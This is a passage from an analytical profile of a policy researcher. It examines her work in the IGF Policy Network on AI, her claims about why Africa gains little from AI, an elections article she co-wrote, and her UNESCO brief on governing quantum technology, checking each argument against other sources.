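Ahmed was in the 19-person group that wrote standard talking points for members and listed the international forums where they might use them. She and 11 others also wrote a section on future topics, including electronic waste and the intersection of AI and quantum technology.

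The evidence for making the network permanent is thin. Its members reached the recommendations through their own meetings, two public sessions and an online survey. The survey drew 24 responses, 20 from people who already took part in IGF activities. Those people know the network best but are also the most likely to want it to continue.

The network cannot make rules, so nobody has to follow its recommendations. According to a footnote in the brief, the network gets its mandate for one year at a time and has no dedicated budget for carrying anything out. Its influence, according to the brief, comes through dialogue. Open discussion creates a shared understanding that can inform the people who do decide, and the network could be a place to test early ideas before governments turn them into international rules. It could also bring up problems that governments have overlooked. The network can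 make its case for resources by publishing recommendations, according to the same footnote.

That is a fair description of how advisory bodies work, but it only answers the objection if decision-makers listen. The UN's new AI bodies offer a partial test of whether they do. In early 2025 the network advised the UN on how to design the scientific panel and the global dialogue. It asked for a panel with two co-chairs and a dialogue that might meet once a year. The UN adopted both features, but they are common enough that it may well have done so anyway. The request that mattered most to the network's own position was to build the dialogue into existing UN forums, particularly the IGF. Governments instead attached it to UN conferences in Geneva and New York.

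A paper for T20 Brasil, the group of think tanks that advised the G20 under Brazil's presidency, cites the network's definition of "interoperability" in AI governance, which suggests that at least some others read its reports. The definition comes from a chapter of the 2023 report that Ahmed did not draft.

### Other groups, and her roles in 2026

The LAS Art Foundation's biography lists Ahmed as a contributor to *Towards Real Diversity and Gender Equality in Artificial Intelligence*. The Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that commissions expert work on responsible AI, published it. The subject fits her earlier research on women and financial technology. The biography does not specify which part she worked on or how much she contributed.

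Her OECD event biography from late 2023 also lists three working groups: Planet Positive 2030, a sustainability project of the engineers' association IEEE; a group on e-commerce and digital economy statistics at the UN trade body UNCTAD; and Partnership on AI's group on demographic data and fairness in algorithms.

Ahmed has fewer documented roles in 2026. Her most recent biographies still name her as head of DepHUB, which remains a member of Partnership on AI. The Policy Network on AI sent advice to the UN's global dialogue in May 2026 and was preparing a new cycle of work. The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence* names Rajendra Pratap Gupta and Audace Niyonkuru as the network's facilitators and mentions no post for Ahmed, though anyone can take part without holding a post.

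## What does she argue about AI and quantum technology, and how strong is the case?

Ahmed gives her fullest account in her own words of why Africa gets so little from AI in an interview with Partnership on AI, a coalition that includes DepHUB. Thalia Khan interviewed her for its *Shaping the Future of AI Policy* after Ahmed gave a short talk at the coalition's policy forum in New York in September 2024. Khan asked about barriers, aid and the Global Digital Compact.

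Ahmed calls the idea that AI is neutral a major misconception. She argues that the chain of labor and materials behind AI follows the same unequal distribution of power as the rest of the world economy, so AI tends to widen existing gaps within and between countries. She therefore traces the most significant barriers to AI in Africa to "international institutions and value chains" that grew out of stronger nations' extraction of human and natural resources, which she says continues. She argues that remedies must address these international causes too, so she wants an equal voice for poorer countries in making the rules, public digital infrastructure, local talent and innovation, and aid that does not create dependency.

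She gives no figures and cites no studies, which is normal in an interview, but several of her claims can be checked against evidence from other sources.

### Two meanings of "not neutral"

Ahmed uses the phrase both for AI systems treating some groups of people worse than others and for a few countries controlling the technology and taking most of the profit. Fixing one of these problems would not fix the other. A bank in Lagos could build a credit model entirely in Nigeria and still turn women down unfairly, while an American model could treat the same women fairly while all the profit went abroad.

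There is decent evidence for both. African languages are badly underrepresented in the training data of most commercial AI systems, which makes the systems less accurate in Africa, according to the OECD's *AI governance in Africa*. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people but, as Tombe and Kilungu (2026) note in *Priorities for Africa*, only 2% of its data centres.

Ahmed's claim that AI will go on to widen inequality is a forecast. The Conversation's *AI in Africa* (2025), by a scholar of the history and future of AI, makes the same forecast, but only for a world "without deliberate action". Ahmed's proposed remedies imply that she also thinks policy could change the outcome.

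### Causes at home and abroad

Her claim about the most significant barriers is a ranking, and she offers nothing to support it. Much recent evidence points to causes inside African countries. In March 2026, officials and experts from 12 of them met in Nairobi to discuss what was stopping governments from carrying out their AI plans. The OECD, which helped organise the workshop, reports constraints of both kinds:

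| Barrier | Causes mostly inside African countries | Causes mostly outside |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Energy and water supply for data centres | A concentrated world market for AI chips; geopolitics |
| Skills | Too few trained engineers and regulators | Trained people leave for jobs abroad |
| Money | Tight budgets and competing priorities | Falling development aid |
| Regulation | Uneven enforcement; weak coordination between ministries | Foreign companies develop most AI systems |

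Internet access is a harder case for Ahmed. Munga (2026) reports in *Africa's Digital Infrastructure Imperative* that only 36% of Africans use the internet, although more than 80% live within reach of a broadband signal. So at least 44% of the population have coverage but do not use the internet. Munga attributes this mainly to a lack of skills and to costs, especially the price of handsets and data. Governments set part of that price, and Ahmed knows this, having criticised Uganda's social media tax and South Africa's import duty on smartphones.

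Munga argues that new demands, such as data centres for AI, keep arriving before those governments have met the old ones. She does not accuse them of neglect. Of the 1,034 African digital policies, laws and regulations that she and her colleagues collected, 90% deal with infrastructure. But this is a count of documents, and it doesn't show how much infrastructure governments have built.

Tombe and Kilungu put more weight on the state. Their main example is Kenya, where young people protested in June 2024 against a bill that would have raised taxes on everyday goods. Networks of accounts, many with AI-generated faces as profile pictures, pushed pro-government hashtags, and the government ordered an internet shutdown. Tombe and Kilungu consider global governance of AI necessary but insufficient, and they argue that African states have "the ultimate responsibility" for institutions that can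 limit AI's harms.

Ahmed could reply, with good reason, that many domestic failings have foreign causes, as the right-hand column of the table suggests. A country may be short of engineers partly because richer countries have hired the ones it trained. A regulator may look weak because the companies it is supposed to regulate have no office in the country.

This reply doesn't explain why African countries differ so much from one another. In Ahmed's own 2021 fintech study, mobile money was widespread in Kenya and rare in Nigeria. Both are former British colonies that trade in the same world economy, so much of that gap must come from something local, such as their regulations or phone companies. Similarly, Egypt has built an Arabic language model, Karnak, and uses it to process government documents, while most African countries don't yet have a national AI strategy.

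The strength of her case also depends on the type of AI. The MIT Kuo Sharper Center complains that people debating Africa's "readiness" for AI lump together crop-disease classifiers and GPT-4, which have very different computing and data needs. Ahmed's account looks close to right for training the largest models, since the chips and most of the capital are abroad. For a tool that advises farmers, the Nairobi workshop found that success depended mainly on good soil and weather data, advisers whom farmers trust, and a price they can afford. A ministry of agriculture can work on all of these without United Nations reform.

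### A different emphasis on elections

Ahmed herself had stressed domestic causes a few months before the interview. In *Researchers*, a June 2024 article for The Conversation, Ahmed and Maru (2024) wrote that AI's effect on African elections would depend on whether people trust the technology and whether African states can regulate its use by all parties, including the ruling one. They list a scarcity of data scientists, limited infrastructure, and gaps in regulation and policy as obstacles, but do not mention extraction.

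The two accounts are compatible if a shortage of data scientists is the immediate obstacle and an unfair world economy causes it. But Ahmed does not make that connection in either text. The article also had a co-author and addressed a narrower question, which may explain the difference.

The article has more examples than the interview. Ghana used facial recognition to verify voters in 2020, and Nigeria used a fingerprint system to find duplicate registrations in 2019. By contrast, the consultancy Cambridge Analytica allegedly targeted Kenyan voters with disinformation in 2017. Ahmed and Maru write that this "potentially influenced the outcome", but they give no evidence that it changed any votes. They also do not report how many duplicates the Nigerian system found. They misdate one example, referring to a 2021 general election in Sierra Leone, which voted in 2018 and 2023.

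They want rules against using AI to manipulate elections or suppress the opposition, with penalties for violators and remedies for victims. They also want African states to develop their own AI systems instead of just importing them, which is hard to reconcile with the shortage of specialists they describe. Nigeria is more realistic about its language model, Atlas. According to the OECD, it accepts that training the largest models is often too expensive and concentrates on good data and on models for particular sectors, such as health and law.

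Nigeria is now discussing election rules of the kind they wanted. Its electoral commission is developing a framework for governing AI ahead of the 2027 general election, and already uses AI for logistics and to detect anomalies, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). A forum in Abuja in October recommended that the commission publish a framework specifically for elections (allAfrica, 2026).

### Would her remedies work?

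Equal representation is the remedy that follows most directly from Ahmed's diagnosis. The UN's new scientific panel on AI already comes close to it, since eight of its 40 members are African, roughly the continent's share of world population. But the panel only advises. It has no authority over the chip companies and few governments that decide who can buy advanced chips.

African states and institutions are also absent from some forums partly by choice. States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that only 25 African states have joined. Tombe and Kilungu point out that the African Union was missing from the 2024 meetings, although the European Union and African civil society groups attended without being member states. Cost may be part of the reason. Still, Ahmed's phrase "systemic exclusion" does not fully describe a forum that about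 half the continent has not joined.

A government with a seat may also fail to represent its citizens. More influence for Kenya at the UN would have done little for the protesters whose internet the government cut off. Ahmed partly anticipates this problem by asking for multistakeholder representation, which would include civil society as well as states.

Digital public infrastructure means shared systems such as digital identity and payments, and her 2021 fintech paper listed much the same systems among the needs of a digital economy. The OECD makes a similar case for shared data, on the grounds that the same investment helps many sectors. But a national identity system is risky because it also gives the state a great deal of information about people. Ahmed and Maru mention criticism that Kenya's system, Huduma Namba, did not protect personal data adequately. It would be safer to have working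 data protection first, but Ahmed does not say in the interview which should come first.

Her argument about aid is stronger. She wants donors to fund infrastructure, education and governance over the long term, and to give up short projects and "tied aid", which the recipient must spend on the donor country's goods and services. AI systems need monitoring and retraining for as long as anyone uses them, and participants at the Nairobi workshop said the money and skills for this are often missing once a pilot ends.

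Masakhane, a grassroots community of African language researchers, would have been a good example for Ahmed. Since 2018 it has developed open benchmarks covering more than 100 African languages, with British support, and it shares benefits with the communities whose languages it uses. That suggests foreign money need not create dependency when local researchers direct the work. But aid budgets are falling, so donors may give less. Ahmed asks for "time bound practical interventions" but doesn't set a deadline or say who would pay. DepHUB's proposal for a world institution for data and AI has the same gap.

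### The UNESCO brief on quantum technology

In 2025 Ahmed extended the argument to quantum technology as lead author of UNESCO's *Human Rights Centered Global Governance of Quantum Technologies*, written with Constance Bommelaer de Leusse of Sciences Po in Paris. It carries a notice that its opinions are the authors' and not necessarily UNESCO's.

Quantum technologies control and measure the behaviour of atoms, electrons or particles of light to compute, communicate or sense things. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and this could let it solve certain problems far faster than an ordinary computer.

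One of those problems protects most private traffic on the internet. When a phone connects to a bank, the two agree on a secret key using a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse, such as multiplying two enormous prime numbers. A large enough quantum computer could reverse the calculation, work out the key and read the messages. Ahmed and de Leusse wrote that quantum computers had not yet shown an advantage over ordinary ones in applications. The risk already exists, though, because a spy agency can store encrypted messages today and read them once it has such a machine.

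The brief mentions two defences. Quantum key distribution sends keys as particles of light, so that eavesdropping leaves traces, but it needs special equipment. Quantum-resistant encryption uses new mathematics and runs on ordinary computers, and the US standards agency published its first finished standards for it in August 2024. The second is much more practical for a government with little money, but Ahmed and de Leusse do not compare the two. Their recommendations do not include switching governments to quantum-resistant encryption. This is a serious omission, because the brief presents broken encryption as a threat to health records, banks and journalists.

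### Who is ahead in quantum technology?

Ahmed and de Leusse use "quantum divide" to mean the gap between countries that have quantum machines, experts and infrastructure and countries that do not. Governments had announced $42 billion of public investment in quantum technology by 2023, and no African country is among the ten largest investors. Africa does have some programmes. For example, IBM made the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg a partner in 2019 and planned to extend access to 15 other African universities. The brief does not report how much anyone has used this access, which would help show whether such partnerships narrow the gap.

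Ahmed had earlier described the divide as one between a rich core and everyone else. On 31 May 2024 she moderated a session on the planned brief at the WSIS Forum, a UN meeting on the information society. According to the automatic transcript in Digital Watch's *Pioneering Responsible Global Governance for Quantum Technologies* (2024), she used a graph from a 2021 report by the UN trade body UNCTAD to argue that the G7 countries gained enormously from successive industrial revolutions and the rest of the world did not. She described quantum investment as "very concentrated within those core countries", though she named China and India among the emerging players.

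The brief's own figures fit this poorly. China, which is outside Ahmed's core, accounts for 38% of the announced public money. That is as much as the combined share of the five G7 members listed separately (the United Kingdom, the United States, Germany, France and Canada), all of which are in the core. Announced money may not be spent, and China's size makes it an unusual case. But its rise suggests that a determined state can overcome a poor starting position, which her account of the barriers to AI leaves little room for.

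### Tracing the 79% figure

Ahmed and de Leusse report that 79% of quantum companies have no woman in a senior position and that only one in 54 applicants for quantum jobs is a woman. They attribute both figures to "a 2023 survey by Quantum Futures", cited by a research group at the London School of Economics (LSE). The group's paper, Josten, Lordan and Robinson's *The City Quantum Summit*, credits the figures to Quantum Futures, a recruitment company whose chief executive spoke at the lunch the paper describes. It does not describe them as survey results and gives no sample size, date or method. The lunch took place in October 2022, and the year 2023 may come from LSE's press release (LSE, 2023), which rounded the 79% to 80%.

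One in 54 is under 2%. In a 2022 survey of people who work on open-source quantum software, 19% of respondents were women, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why the quantum revolution risks leaving women behind* (2026). Job applicants and volunteer programmers are different groups, but a tenfold difference is a reason not to treat the recruiter's number as typical of the field. Women are clearly a minority in the field, but it is uncertain how small a minority, and Ahmed and de Leusse acknowledge that research on the question is limited.

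They also warn that quantum technology could enable harassment and disinformation aimed at women. They take these concerns from a UNESCO report on generative AI and do not explain what a quantum computer would add.

Their recommendations are mostly broad. They want investment in electricity, computing power and connectivity in the Global South, more university courses and scholarships, and discussion of quantum technology in existing forums such as the Internet Governance Forum. They also want companies to share resources and audit their hiring, and UNESCO to help shape a global framework based on human rights. Electricity and connectivity are the safest of these investments, because they would help even if useful quantum computers never arrived. The call for data on women in the field is also sensible, and Ahmed had made the same request for AI in 2020.

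### Why would anyone share it?

Ahmed presented the brief at the WSIS Forum in Geneva on 8 July 2025. The panel was friendly. It included De Leusse and Pieter Vermaas, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology who heads the lab where Ahmed is a PhD candidate, according to ITU's *Human Rights-Centered Global Governance of Quantum Technologies* (2025). Audience members asked the harder questions.

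According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Human Rights-Centered Global Governance of Quantum Technologies* (2025), Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a retired professor, asked what "quantum governance" added. He complained of "a growing confusion about governance", with separate versions for the internet, cyberspace and connected devices. He asked whether the new concept rested on the definition of internet governance that governments agreed in Tunis in 2005, and how it related to the UN's planned dialogue on AI. Ahmed and De Leusse both responded, but neither addressed the question about AI. Ahmed said that much of the investment goes into quantum communication, sensing and a future quantum internet, which ties quantum governance to internet governance. De Leusse considered quantum technology and the internet separate but thought the Tunis principle, that governments, business and technical experts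 work together, should apply to both.

Another question was how to persuade countries that have the technology to share it with those that cannot afford it. The transcript attributes this question to Chris Buckridge, but the text there is garbled and a different man may have asked it. Ahmed answered that "it depends on cooperation, and UNESCO might be the platform for that". This mostly restates the problem, since the questioner wanted to know why countries would cooperate. Vermaas added that people should start developing the technology in other countries and "see what comes out".

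Vermaas had given a better answer at the 2024 session. He argued that if quantum computers threaten encryption, every country needs the new protection, not just the rich ones. Rich countries have a selfish reason to help, because their own citizens' data pass through other countries' networks and banks. This reasoning does not extend to sharing the computers themselves. Neil Abroug, who worked on France's quantum strategy, told the same session about new French export controls on quantum technology, meant to stop powerful machines from becoming a security threat without restricting research cooperation. A government that fears what a rival could decrypt has a strong reason not to share the computers, and Ahmed's brief proposes nothing that would change that.

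### Loss of control and catastrophic risk

In the interview, the elections article and the quantum brief, Ahmed does not discuss whether people could lose control of advanced AI or whether AI could cause a global catastrophe. She mentions "safety and security" once in the interview, in a list of things that unequal power will shape. The quantum brief covers security mainly as a matter of encryption, privacy and rivalry between states. DepHUB's 2023 submission to the UN mentions existential risk once, but she did not sign it.

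Munga, by contrast, warns that international attention to AI and "frontier technological risks" must not push aside the work of connecting people to the internet. Ahmed does not state a view on this in any of these texts. She might agree, or she might think that countries with no say over advanced AI have the most to fear from a loss of control over it.
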